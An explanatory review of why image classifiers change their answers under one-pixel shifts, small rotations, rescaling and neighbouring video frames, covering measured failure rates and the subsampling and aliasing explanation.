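# Image classifier failures under small shifts, rotations and rescaling, and on naturally hard photographs

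## What are these failures, and what are they said to show?

An image classifier is a computer program that labels what a picture shows. On standard tests, the best classifiers are about as accurate as people. Yet moving the whole picture by one pixel, turning it slightly, or making it a little larger or smaller can change a classifier's answer, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. There are also ordinary, unedited photographs that people recognise but many classifiers mislabel. Researchers have studied both kinds of error since the 2010s, and they disagree about what the errors reveal.

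Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, placed a photograph of a Kuvasz, a large white sheepdog, inside a bigger frame and moved it vertically in tiny steps, filling the space around it by inpainting. At each position they recorded the score that InceptionResNet-V2, a 134-layer network, gave to the correct breed. Shifting the photograph by a single pixel could make that score drop sharply. The score for the correct class also dropped when they slightly enlarged a picture of a lotion bottle, and between consecutive frames of a BBC film in which a polar bear barely moves. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such drops are, but InceptionResNet-V2 was the most accurate of the three networks they tested.

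### What a classifier computes

The classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. From these it computes one raw number for every label, and the softmax then turns the raw numbers into positive scores that add up to one. If the raw numbers are z₁, z₂, …, zₖ, then label i receives the score exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)). The label with the highest score, the top label, is the classifier's answer, and that score is its confidence. A score can fall a long way without changing the answer, as long as no other label overtakes it, so studies that count changed answers report something different from studies that measure falling scores.

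Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose most commonly used version has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Software usually prepares a picture by resizing it to 256 by 256 pixels and cutting out a window of 224 by 224, as Shifman and Weiss (2024) describe in *Lost in Translation*. Sliding this window one pixel to the right removes a column of pixels on the left and adds a new one on the right, much as when a camera turns slightly. This is called a crop shift. In a cyclic shift, the column that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge, which doesn't happen with a real camera. When Shifman and Weiss slid the window across a photograph of a golf ball, keeping the whole ball in view, the probability that DINOv2, a large and much more recent vision model, gave to "golf ball" jumped up and down within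 a few pixels.

InceptionResNet-V2 is a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A filter is a short list of weights. For example, if a row of pixels is 0 0 9 9 0 0 0 and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, the result is 0 9 0 −9 0 0, where the 9 marks the start of a bright patch. Networks commonly then set negative values to zero, which leaves 0 9 0 0 0 0. If the bright patch moves one pixel to the right, the same steps give 0 0 9 0 0 0. The output shifts by the same amount as the input, a property called equivariance.

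Invariance, by contrast, means that the output stays the same when the input moves. A network can get from equivariance to invariance by pooling, which merges several neighbouring values into one, such as by taking their maximum or average. In the example, the maximum over the whole row is 9 both times. Azulay and Weiss prove more generally that if shifting the image only shifts a filter's responses, the sum of those responses over all positions cannot change, because it adds up the same numbers.

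Real networks stack dozens of such layers, each of which processes the grids of responses (feature maps) from the layer before. To save computation, most networks also use subsampling, or stride, which keeps only every second, third or later value in a grid. In the toy example, keeping the first, third and fifth values retains the 9 for the shifted row but loses it for the original. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) attributed the drastic changes in output to careless subsampling, which causes aliasing, where fine detail appears as coarse detail.

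### The expectation that failed

The hope of recognising things wherever they appear predates ImageNet by three decades. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network, modelled on a theory of the visual cortex, in which two types of cell alternate. An S-cell responds to a particular feature at a particular place, and all the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights. A C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one of a small group of S-cells does, so it still responds if the feature moves within the area that group covers. The planes shrink towards the end of the network, until each of the last ones has a single C-cell whose range covers the whole input. The network therefore contains early forms of shared filters, pooling and thinning.

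Fukushima simulated the network on a grid of 16 by 16 points. He presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, at a random position every time, and reported that the response of the last layer "is not affected by the pattern's position at all". In his introduction he wrote, more cautiously, "little affected". The evidence was slight by later standards, and the experiment used no photographs. With ten digits, the network worked only if he adjusted its parameters well and presented the patterns skilfully, and he suspected that it had too few planes.

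The belief that convolutional networks are shift-invariant spread much further than the evidence for it. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, recall that these networks "were for a long time thought to be shift-invariant" because of convolution and pooling. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, collect statements of the belief, including one from 2018 by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of deep learning, who wrote that convolution makes networks "innately capture" the property. Biscione and Bowers trace the belief to two confusions. People mistook equivariance for invariance, although convolution provides only equivariance and thinning can spoil even that. They also confused two abilities: recognising a new dog in a place where the training pictures had shown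 dogs, and learning an object in one place and then recognising it in another, as people do without effort.

Others expected the networks to learn invariance from examples, regardless of how much the architecture provided. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a "widespread consensus" that they could, but uncertainty about how. One account attributed this to pooling, another to the growing area of the image that feeds each unit in the deeper layers. The training procedure gave the expectation some support. Each time a picture is used in training, the software crops it at a random position. The network is therefore as likely to receive a given view as the same view shifted by one pixel, and both have the same label, which seems a very good way to teach it to ignore such a shift.

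The sheepdog is evidence against both hopes, since InceptionResNet-V2 has convolution and pooling and was trained with random crops. Newer models have this problem too. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures in words, whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but after a cyclic shift of two pixels to the left it answered "no". The probabilities of the answers changed greatly, so the different answer was not the result of a small change near 50%. Rewording the question also changed the "yes" to a "no", which suggests that such models are unstable for reasons beyond how they process pixels.

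### From odd errors to a claim about perception

These errors matter beyond engineering because some people take them to show that classifiers recognise objects by processes that differ in kind from human perception (the "unlike-humans thesis"). This is a stronger claim than that classifiers are worse than people at coping with shifts, since a difference in performance doesn't require a difference in process. A short-sighted person, for example, is worse at reading road signs than a sharp-sighted one, but both read them in the same way.

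The thesis took shape around images that researchers had built to make networks fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They could make AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network, label various pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They wrote of "blind spots" in the networks but drew no conclusion about human vision. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They started from random images and repeatedly altered them, keeping the versions that raised the network's confidence in some label. The results were patches of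 static and abstract patterns that people could not recognise but that AlexNet assigned to familiar classes with over 99% confidence. They argued that this exposed differences between how networks and humans recognise objects, and they read the earlier result by Szegedy and colleagues in the same way, as "a major difference" between the two kinds of vision. Many of their patterns, however, contained a fragment of the right object that a person could pick out once told the label, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, which complicates that view a little.

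### Searched for, applied, or found

Szegedy, Nguyen and their colleagues made crafted attacks, which are inputs altered by a search for a change that makes a particular model fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines the small-change variety by perturbations that are "small but intentionally worst-case". Szegedy and colleagues found that these searched-for changes did far more harm than random noise on handwritten digits. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of the answers correct. They suggested that the harmful inputs might be so improbable that a test set would almost never contain one, yet lie close to virtually every picture in it.

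A one-pixel shift needs no search. The experimenter chooses it in advance, without regard to any one model's weaknesses, applies it to every picture and counts how many answers change. Pictures also get shifted like this in ordinary use. The tests in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) fall in between. The paper calls most earlier attacks "quite contrived" and uses plain rotations and shifts instead. In some tests the transformation was drawn at random. Others tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gave 775 versions of each picture, and counted a failure if any version fooled the network. Each version is fairly ordinary (the rotations stop at 30 degrees), but picking the worst of 775 is still a crude search.

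A naturally hard image is an unedited photograph that classifiers get wrong although people can recognise what it shows. Researchers build collections of these images by choosing photographs rather than altering them. One common method is adversarial filtration, which runs a chosen model over a large pool of pictures and discards those the model gets right. Other collections rely on careful matching. NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 samples that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, so that a model cannot do well by ignoring the picture. The frames of the polar bear fall between these photographs and the shifts, because a film crew recorded them with no classifier in mind and the tiny change from one frame to the next came from the bear's own movement.

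Azulay and Weiss give the main reason to put more trust in failures that involve less interference with the image. Crafted attacks often involve highly unnatural changes, so a defender of the networks can reply that nobody should have expected the networks to withstand them. The defender can't say that about a sheepdog moved down by one pixel. But it is far from obvious that such failures are better evidence that classifiers recognise things differently from people. That thesis concerns the process of recognition, and a wrong answer shows only the result. A network that recognised dogs much as people do, but thinned its feature maps carelessly, might also fail after a one-pixel shift. A network may misclassify a photograph simply because its training pictures never showed that object from that side. And a collection assembled from one model's mistakes will make models look bad, whatever the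 reason for the mistakes. The strength of the sheepdog example depends first of all on how many other pictures produce the same kind of failure.

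## How often do small shifts, rescalings and rotations change the answer?

For the first version of their paper, in 2018, Azulay and Weiss drew 200 photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept out of training. They slid each photograph vertically, as they had the sheepdog, and checked whether any one-pixel shift moved the correct class into or out of the network's five highest-scoring labels. This happened for about 28% of the photographs. But each photograph was tested at many positions, so it had many chances to show such a jump, and the figure gives little idea of how often any particular one-pixel shift changes the answer.

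### One pixel at a time

For the journal version of 2019, Azulay and Weiss measured that directly. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six convolutional networks, among them VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNet-V2 (16, 50 and 134 layers deep), and gave the networks pairs of images that differed by one pixel. They made the pairs in four ways:

- **Crop.** They made a crop shift of one pixel.
- **Black embedding.** They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
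- **Inpainted embedding.** They did the same, but filled the background by inpainting.
- **Rescaling.** They changed the size of the embedded photograph by one pixel.

For each pair they recorded whether the top label changed. They also recorded how far the network's score moved, averaged over the photographs.

With the black embedding, a one-pixel change altered the top label for between 11% and 29% of the photographs, depending on the network. With the crop, the range was about 5% to 14%. The paper's headline figure of nearly 30% is the upper end of these results. The crop figures are the better guide to ordinary use, since real cameras don't shrink the scene and place it on a black background. Even at the lowest rate, about one photograph in twenty gets a different label after a change that hardly anyone would notice.

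When the label changes, the network may go from a right answer to a wrong one, from a wrong answer to a right one, or from one wrong answer to another. Neither image in a crop pair is harder on average, so overall accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. This is why an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the problem.

Embedding gives higher rates mainly because it makes the picture smaller. VGG16 and ResNet-50 take an input 224 pixels wide and were trained mostly on photographs that filled it. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph and found that at around 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the answer about 10% of the time. At around 100 pixels, the more modern networks changed their answer about 30% of the time. They concluded that the networks had learned to ignore shifts only in pictures similar to their training data. The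 networks are also less accurate on small pictures. In the 2018 version of the paper, accuracy fell below 50% when the photographs were shown at half size in random places, compared with 71% to 80% on the ordinary test. A smaller change is enough to flip a low-confidence answer, and Azulay and Weiss did find that answers flipped more often when confidence in the top label was low.

They stress that they did not search for harmful changes. Trying many shifts on each photograph and keeping the worst would have produced higher rates, but those rates would not have estimated how often a user would see an answer change for no good reason.

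Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) got similar figures with another method in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They turned each ImageNet validation picture into sequences of more than 30 frames, in which the picture slides from right to left by a pixel per frame, gradually rotates, or gradually changes size. They then measured how often the top label changed from one frame to the next, which they call the flip probability. For AlexNet it was 11.0% when sliding, 13.1% when rotating and 23.5% when rescaling. They give other networks' rates as percentages of AlexNet's, from which ResNet-50's flip probabilities work out at about 4.8%, 6.8% and 11.3%. These rates can't establish whether rescaling is more harmful than shifting, because there is no common unit for comparing the sizes of their steps.

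Shifman and Weiss later tested ResNet-50 by shifting the crop of 1,000 validation images by one pixel, and the label changed for 5.5% of them. The rate for this network was therefore around one in twenty in two separate measurements, near the bottom of the range Azulay and Weiss reported for crops.

AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG16 from 2014, and ResNet-50 and InceptionResNet-V2 from 2015 and 2016, so their failure rates may not match those of current systems. Newer models still have the problem, though. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that shifts changed a vision-language model's answer at least once for about 16% to 17% of images.

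### A random shift and the worst shift

It makes a large difference whether a test counts how often a random shift changes the label or how many images change label at least once across all the allowed shifts. Shifman and Weiss define consistency as the fraction of cases, over images and randomly chosen shifts, in which the network gives the shifted image the same label as the original. Their other measure is the fraction of images whose label stays the same under every allowed shift, so it can never be higher than consistency.

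In Shifman and Weiss's tests, ResNet-50 kept the same label after 94.5% of random one-pixel shifts (its consistency), but only 86.45% of images kept their label under every one-pixel shift. With nine-pixel shifts, these figures fell to 91.6% and 69.78%. Most of the drop in the second figure comes from the larger number of possible shifts, since a typical nine-pixel shift is only slightly more likely to change the label than a typical one-pixel shift.

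If each one-pixel shift independently had a 5.5% chance of changing an image's label, just four shifts (up, down, left and right) would change the label of 1 − 0.945⁴, or about 20%, of images. The real figure is well below that, so the changes must be concentrated in certain images, while many others keep the same label under any one-pixel shift.

To find out whether a harmful transformation exists, researchers have looked for the worst case, as Fawzi and Frossard (2015) did in *Manitest* before Azulay and Weiss. For each image, they searched for the smallest transformation that changed the label, allowing any combination of shifts, rotations and rescalings. To measure a transformation's size, they followed the shortest path of gradually transformed pictures from the original to the altered one, added up the small pixel differences along it, and divided by the overall magnitude of the image's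 pixel values. Comparing only the first and last pictures, by contrast, can make a slight shift look as large as a big rotation once the object no longer overlaps its old position.

They applied this to a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network classified about 77% of the test pictures correctly. For images with average or below-average scores, the altered picture that changed the answer was hardly distinguishable from the original. This was early evidence that the weakness exists, but searching for the smallest change that alters the answer doesn't measure how often changes of that size do so.

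### Shifts and rotations of up to thirty degrees

Engstrom and colleagues, who credit Fawzi and Frossard with the first observation, measured random and worst-case failures side by side. They rotated each picture around its centre by an angle θ and then shifted it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically, so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

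They calculated values between pixels by interpolation and filled the empty space with black. The angle could be up to 30 degrees either way and the shift up to roughly 10% of the picture's width or height. This meant 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. They tested one random setting per picture, the worst of ten random settings, and the worst of the full grid of 775. They also tested shifts and rotations separately. The accuracies of the networks with standard training were as follows:

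| What the network is given | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Random shift | 98.61% | 88.54% | 73.24% |
| Random rotation | 95.68% | 75.36% | 67.90% |
| Random shift and rotation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst shift on the grid | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Worst rotation on the grid | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
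| Worst of 10 random shifts and rotations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

How robust the same ResNet-50 appears depends on how the shifts and rotations are chosen. Its ImageNet accuracy falls by less than 3 percentage points under a random shift, by almost 13 under a random shift and rotation, and by more than 44 under the worst combination for each picture. In the worst case, accuracy is 31.42%, because a picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all 775 combinations tested. That is not the accuracy to expect from a slightly tilted camera.

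A thirty-degree rotation is also large enough for anyone to notice. People can generally still say what such a photograph shows, so the errors are real failures of recognition. But they differ from the one-pixel flips, where a person would struggle to tell the two images apart. The table suggests that rotation causes most of the drop in accuracy, since in every column a random rotation lowers accuracy by more than a random shift does.

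The worst-of-ten row is perhaps the most troubling for anyone using these networks. Ten random attempts reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.62% to 20.13%, without using the network's weights or the results of earlier attempts.

Gradient search, a more sophisticated attack, was much less effective. It is the standard way to craft changes to individual pixels. Here it starts from a random transformation, calculates which small adjustment would most increase the network's error, makes it and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 200 steps. On ImageNet it left accuracy at 63.12%, about the same as a single random transformation did. On CIFAR-10 it left accuracy at 62.69%, slightly higher than after a random transformation. It clearly beat one random try only on MNIST, where ten random tries still did more damage.

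They explained this by plotting the network's error against the angle and the shift. The plots had many low peaks, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on one of them. They also marked every angle at which the network was wrong for 50 random ImageNet pictures. These angles were scattered, with gaps between them, so a network may misread a picture at one angle, read it correctly when it is tilted a little more, and misread it again beyond that. This pattern is much more like the jumping score for the golf ball than a fixed limit beyond which every answer is wrong. The network misread most pictures at only a small number of the grid's settings, but it misread a significant minority at 20% or more of the settings.

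Networks still fail when the whole picture stays in view. Rotating and shifting a picture can push parts of it out of the frame, and the network may need those parts. To test whether this explains the failures, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded every picture with a black canvas large enough to keep all of it in view, and trained networks on the padded pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy was 73.60% for unmoved pictures, 46.59% for random transformations and 15.38% for the worst ones, which is lower than without the canvas. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy was 6.55%.

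The control does partly support the objection, however. For CIFAR-10 pictures that were only shifted, worst-case accuracy rose from 66.17% to 83.38% when nothing could leave the frame, so lost content had probably caused a good part of the damage. On ImageNet, the canvas lowered worst-case accuracy under shifts from 60.42% to 28.03%, so the surroundings also affect the result. Engstrom and colleagues saw this again when they filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead of black. Networks trained with one filling lost a lot of accuracy when tested with the other. These experiments therefore partly measure how networks respond to borders that no camera would produce.

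### Neighbouring frames of a video

Video avoids the problem of borders because no image has to be transformed. Two frames recorded a fraction of a second apart usually show the same object in almost the same place, so a classifier should give them the same label.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took 56,209 frames from a large collection of YouTube videos, each from a different shot of a single object, and used some for training and others for testing. For each test frame, they also extracted the five frames before it and the five after it at 15 frames per second, up to a third of a second away. They trained each of 12 network designs on the 23 classes in the videos twice, once from scratch and once starting from a version already trained on ImageNet. Training on the video frames mattered because networks trained only on ImageNet were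 on average 27 percentage points less accurate on these videos, and their errors might have reflected unfamiliar material rather than sensitivity to small changes between frames.

Their measure is P(f(d(x)) = y | f(x) = y), the probability that the network f is right about the neighbouring frame d(x), given that it was right about the first frame x, where y is the correct label. This probability fell as the frames got further apart, but only slightly. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) report in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* that the best networks lost about 3% over intervals of up to 0.3 seconds, which they thought too small to settle whether video was a real difficulty for classifiers. They also pointed out that nobody had looked at the frames. In a third of a second a dog can turn its head away or the camera can swing past it, in which case a changed answer may be reasonable.

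Shankar and colleagues therefore had four expert reviewers check 71,660 pairs of frames from two video collections. The reviewers rejected a pair if there was significant motion, a significant change of background or blur, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They looked at one pair at a time, since people watching a whole series of frames can miss large changes. They then discussed every rejected or doubtful pair and kept it only if a strict majority found the frames similar. They kept about 81% of the pairs. This left 3,139 starting frames, each with a median of 20 similar neighbours within about 0.3 seconds of it.

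A network got credit for a starting frame only if it classified every similar frame correctly. By this measure, the median network lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on the first collection and 10 on the second. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 52.5% on the first collection. The best network, a ResNet-152 with further training on video frames, fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first collection and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the second. InceptionResNet-V2, the network that failed on the sheepdog, had no further training on video frames and fell from 75.7% to 58.7% on the first collection.

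The 3% and 16% figures differ mostly because the first measures errors on a typical neighbouring frame and the second on the worst one. Gu and colleagues tested frames at a fixed distance in time, while Shankar and colleagues counted a failure if the network got any frame within that distance wrong. Suppose a network misclassifies each of 20 neighbouring frames in 3 out of 100 videos. The share of videos with at least one error is 3% if the same three videos fail every time, but 60% if three different videos fail each time. Testing one distance at a time gives 3% in both cases. Shankar and colleagues' figure is more useful to someone who needs every frame to be right, such as the maker of a self-driving car, and Gu and colleagues' is more useful to someone who will look at only one frame.

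Large visible differences from the starting frame account for little of the drop in accuracy. When Shankar and colleagues ran the ResNet-152 on the frames from before the review, the drop was only one to two points larger. Video compression, which stores some frames only as differences from others, doesn't explain most of the drop either. The network still lost at least 10 points whichever type of compressed frame they left out. They also tested all the networks on the same difficult frames, choosing for each video the neighbour that the most networks misclassified instead of each network's own worst frame. The drops were smaller but still substantial, so the networks fail partly on the same frames.

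These results are the best evidence that small everyday changes cause errors even when nobody applies a transformation. They are weaker evidence about shifts, because objects in a video also turn, bend and pass through different light. Gu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97, across their 24 trained networks, between steadiness from one video frame to the next and steadiness under small artificial shifts. I would not rely much on that number without accounting for accuracy, because the more accurate networks did better on both tests, which would produce a high correlation even if the two kinds of error had different causes.

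The changes between frames are also very different from crafted attacks. A typical crafted attack may alter each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. Gu and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and found that the largest pixel change in each pair averaged 213 steps. Almost none of the pairs that fooled a network stayed within the 16-step limit. Changes this large can occur while the picture as a whole looks the same, because when a sharp edge moves by one pixel, the pixels beside it can go from nearly black to nearly white. A network could therefore withstand every attack within that limit and still fail on ordinary video.

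### Are more accurate networks steadier?

Azulay and Weiss reported in 2018 that the deeper and more accurate of their three networks changed their answers more often. But Gu and colleagues found that their more accurate networks were steadier, both between video frames and under small shifts. They attributed the disagreement to embedding, which makes test pictures very different from training pictures. Embedding can't be the whole explanation, because Azulay and Weiss also tested crops without shrinking the photographs, and the deeper, more accurate networks still changed their answers more often.

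The flip probabilities from Hendrycks and Dietterich may explain both findings. When images shifted one pixel at a time, VGG-19 changed its answer less often than the shallower and less accurate VGG-11 (about 4.5% against 5.7%), and ResNet-50 less often than ResNet-18 (about 4.8% against 6.9%). But ResNet-50 changed its answer slightly more often than VGG-19, despite being more accurate. Accuracy and steadiness improved together within each family, but switching families could improve one without the other. A comparison of three networks from three families, like the one in 2018, can therefore easily show the more accurate networks to be either more or less steady.

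Gu and colleagues found that their networks' predictions were about as stable under a 16-pixel shift as under a one-pixel shift, and more stable under shifts of exactly four or eight pixels than under either. They suspected that the convolutional architecture caused this pattern.

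## Why does a shifted image get a different answer?

The greater stability under shifts of exactly four or eight pixels suggests that subsampling is involved, because convolutional networks usually subsample by factors of two. Without subsampling, a shift would not affect the answer, except through changes at the edges of the picture. The feature maps would move with the picture, and ResNet-50 and InceptionResNet-V2 average each of their last maps over all positions (global pooling), which gives the same result wherever the responses lie. Azulay and Weiss stress that this would hold for any picture, even one very unlike the training pictures.

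### What subsampling does to a row of numbers

Zhang uses the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 to show how subsampling breaks this. Max-pooling by two replaces each successive pair with its larger value, which gives 0 1 0 1. If the row shifts cyclically by one step, every pair contains one 0 and one 1, so the output is 1 1 1 1. The shift alone doubles the sum of the output from 2 to 4.

Max-pooling combines two operations, and only the second causes the problem. The first takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. When the input shifts, this row shifts by the same amount, so its sum stays 6. The second keeps every other value, which leaves 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1 depending on the alignment. A shift of two steps is harmless, because the network keeps the same values, one place further along.

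A layer that keeps every s-th value is therefore guaranteed to shift its output along with its input only when the shift is a multiple of s. These factors multiply across layers, so with five layers that each halve the resolution, the shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss put the total factor for InceptionResNet-V2 at 60. With that factor, the architecture guarantees the same answer for only one in 3,600 possible shifts (60 × 60, for the two directions), and never for a one-pixel shift.

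### When is it safe to discard values?

The sampling theorem gives the condition for discarding values without losing information. Any row of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, measured here in cycles per position. Regularly spaced samples determine the whole row if the sampling frequency is more than twice the highest frequency in it. Keeping every s-th value gives a sampling frequency of 1/s, so all the waves must have frequencies below 1/(2s). For s = 2, each wave must take more than four positions to complete a cycle. Faster waves cause aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of 1 0 1 0 1 0 gives either 1 1 1 or 0 0 0, so the finest stripes turn into a uniform area whose brightness depends on which value is kept first.

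Researchers knew about this problem long before ImageNet. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (1992), Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues studied wavelets, which split a signal into coarse and fine parts and subsample each part. They chose an input whose representation had only one non-zero number. When they shifted the input by one sample, non-zero numbers appeared throughout the coarse and fine parts.

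Simoncelli and colleagues concluded that a system that subsamples can't be invariant, and defined a weaker property, shiftability. A subsampled representation is shiftable if interpolating between the remaining samples gives the response at any position, including the discarded ones. The samples may change when the input moves, but they still describe the same underlying curve. The researchers proved that a representation is shiftable exactly when it has no aliasing.

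Azulay and Weiss used shiftability to prove that global pooling can be invariant even after subsampling. Let r(x) be a filter's response at position x, and let the xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. If the map is shiftable, then

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed function that sets how much each sample contributes at a given distance. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

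Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K is the total of B over all distances, which is the same for every sample. The left-hand side is the sum over the full map, which a shift cannot change, so the sum over the samples can't change either. The proof also covers pictures whose parts move by different amounts, as long as each feature and the area of the picture it is computed from lie inside a part that moves as a whole.

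The same result has a version in terms of frequencies, which shows where the error comes from when a map isn't shiftable. It follows from a theorem that Smith (2007), in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, proves for a row of N values. Let X(k) be the Fourier coefficient, a complex number that gives the size and phase of the wave that completes k cycles over the row. The sum of every s-th value is then

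(1/s) × [X(0) + X(N/s) + X(2N/s) + … + X((s − 1)N/s)].

X(0) is the sum of the whole row, so shifting the row doesn't change it. The other terms belong to waves at multiples of the sampling frequency. These waves complete a whole number of cycles between samples, so each has the same value at every sample. When the row moves by d places, the phase of the term X(jN/s) turns by jd/s of a full circle, and that value changes. After s places every term returns to its original phase, so shifts by multiples of s have no effect.

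In Zhang's example, the longer row 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 has an average of 3/4 and contains an alternating wave of height 1/4. (It also contains a slower wave, which cancels out of both sums.) One alignment samples only the troughs of the alternating wave, so its four samples average 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 and add up to 2. The other samples only the crests, so its four samples average 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 and add up to 4.

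### Why a blur does not restore the guarantee

The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes the fast waves. If networks consisted only of filters, enough blurring would solve the problem. But they also contain nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, often after the network has added or subtracted a constant. Azulay and Weiss show the effect on a single spike, blurred with the weights 1 4 6 4 1:

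| Step | Original | Sum | Shifted by one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Subtract 5, then apply ReLU | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

The last row of their published table has a 6 instead of the 1, which makes the sums 0 and 6. Those values would result if the ReLU kept values above 5 without subtracting the 5. The standard calculation gives sums of 0 and 1. Their conclusion still holds, because the blur kept the sums equal through the subsampling and the ReLU then made them unequal.

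This happens because a one-pixel shift of the input is only half a step in the smaller map. Both sets of samples describe the same smooth bump, but one includes its peak and the other has a value on either side of it. Interpolation would recover the peak from either set, but the ReLU acts on each sample separately, so the bump passes the threshold when its peak is sampled and disappears when it isn't. A perfect blur wouldn't prevent this. Azulay and Weiss also work through that case, where the samples are either a single 1 or two values of about 0.64 with smaller ones around them. Both sets add up to 1, but a threshold between 0.64 and 1 removes every value in the second set but not the 1 in the first.

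Nonlinear steps add higher frequencies to a signal. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a single smooth wave, which gains faster waves when it passes through a nonlinearity. How much this harms a real network depends on its learned weights and constants, so the effectiveness of blurring and other repairs can't be predicted from theory alone.

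### Evidence from inside trained networks

Zhang looked for the predicted pattern in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The network halves its feature maps five times. He used cyclic shifts and made the filters wrap around the picture too, so edges could not affect the result. For every possible shift, he compared the feature maps of the shifted picture with shifted copies of the original maps. Before the first halving, they matched perfectly. After it, they matched only for even shifts, and each further halving doubled the required multiple. The fifth halving shrinks the 32-by-32 picture to a single position, so no shift that moves the picture is guaranteed to produce matching maps.

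This may also explain the result for four and eight pixels. A four-pixel shift passes through the first two halvings without aliasing error, and an eight-pixel shift through the first three, while a one-pixel shift causes errors from the first halving onwards. Gu and colleagues found a 16-pixel shift about as harmful as a one-pixel shift, although by this reasoning it should be safer than an eight-pixel shift. This is perhaps because a larger shift also changes more of what is in the picture.

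To measure how the errors affect the answers, Azulay and Weiss trained an extra classifier on the output of each of several intermediate layers in networks trained on ImageNet. With early layers, shifting the crop by one pixel changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Deeper layers come after both more nonlinear steps and more subsampling, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

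A more direct test is to remove the subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, and both were about 80% accurate. The one without subsampling never changed its answer after a shift, even when they shrank the pictures to sizes it had not seen in training and placed them on a black background. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, but it covers only small pictures, because keeping every value takes too much computation for large ones.

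A network with subsampling could learn filters that blur its feature maps enough to avoid aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How convolutional neural networks deal with aliasing*, checked whether ResNet-34, a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet, had done so. They compared the frequencies in its feature maps just before and after each of seven subsampling points. Roughly half of the frequency components after subsampling were aliased, and in most of those, several frequencies had merged into one. The later layers had the most aliasing.

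But the amount of aliasing was almost the same for pictures that ResNet-34 classified correctly and for those it got wrong. Ribeiro and Schön concluded that aliasing has little to do with how well a network classifies ordinary test pictures. A second experiment suggests why. They trained networks to tell apart 400 striped patterns, some of which become indistinguishable when a picture is shrunk to half its size. A 20-layer network reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its components were aliased. When the patterns were noisy, more filters in each layer helped, but more layers did not. Apparently, when one feature map loses information, the network can recover it from others.

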